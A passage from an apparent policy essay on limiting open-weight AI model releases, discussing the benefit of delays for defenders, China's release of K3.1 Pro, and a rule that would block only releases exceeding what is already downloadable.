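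Even a temporary delay is useful. In 84 days, Firefox and Chrome can each ship 12 weekly updates. But defenders benefit only if they use the time and have access to a model good enough to find flaws before attackers do.

The objection is also weaker for hosted models, because American law applies to a company in California whatever model it runs. This matters most for models as large as K3, and less each year as the models that people can run at home improve.

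Other governments may come to want limits too, because criminals can use open weights against the country that published them. A model capable of breaking into American companies could also be used against Chinese ones. But there is no sign yet that Beijing has stopped an open release. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights the day after China's planning agency promised new safety standards, and open releases still suit national policy.

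Without an agreement with China, a government could still act by blocking only releases that would add significantly to what anyone can already download. American developers would then be free to match K3.1 Pro, and the limit would apply only to releases that went beyond it. The export rule of January 2025, since dropped, was similar in that it did not control closed weights less capable than the best open ones. The weakness of this approach is that the baseline rises with each release. Each model slightly above the last might pass as a small addition, and after a few rounds the best downloadable model could be far more dangerous than any that officials would have approved in one step.
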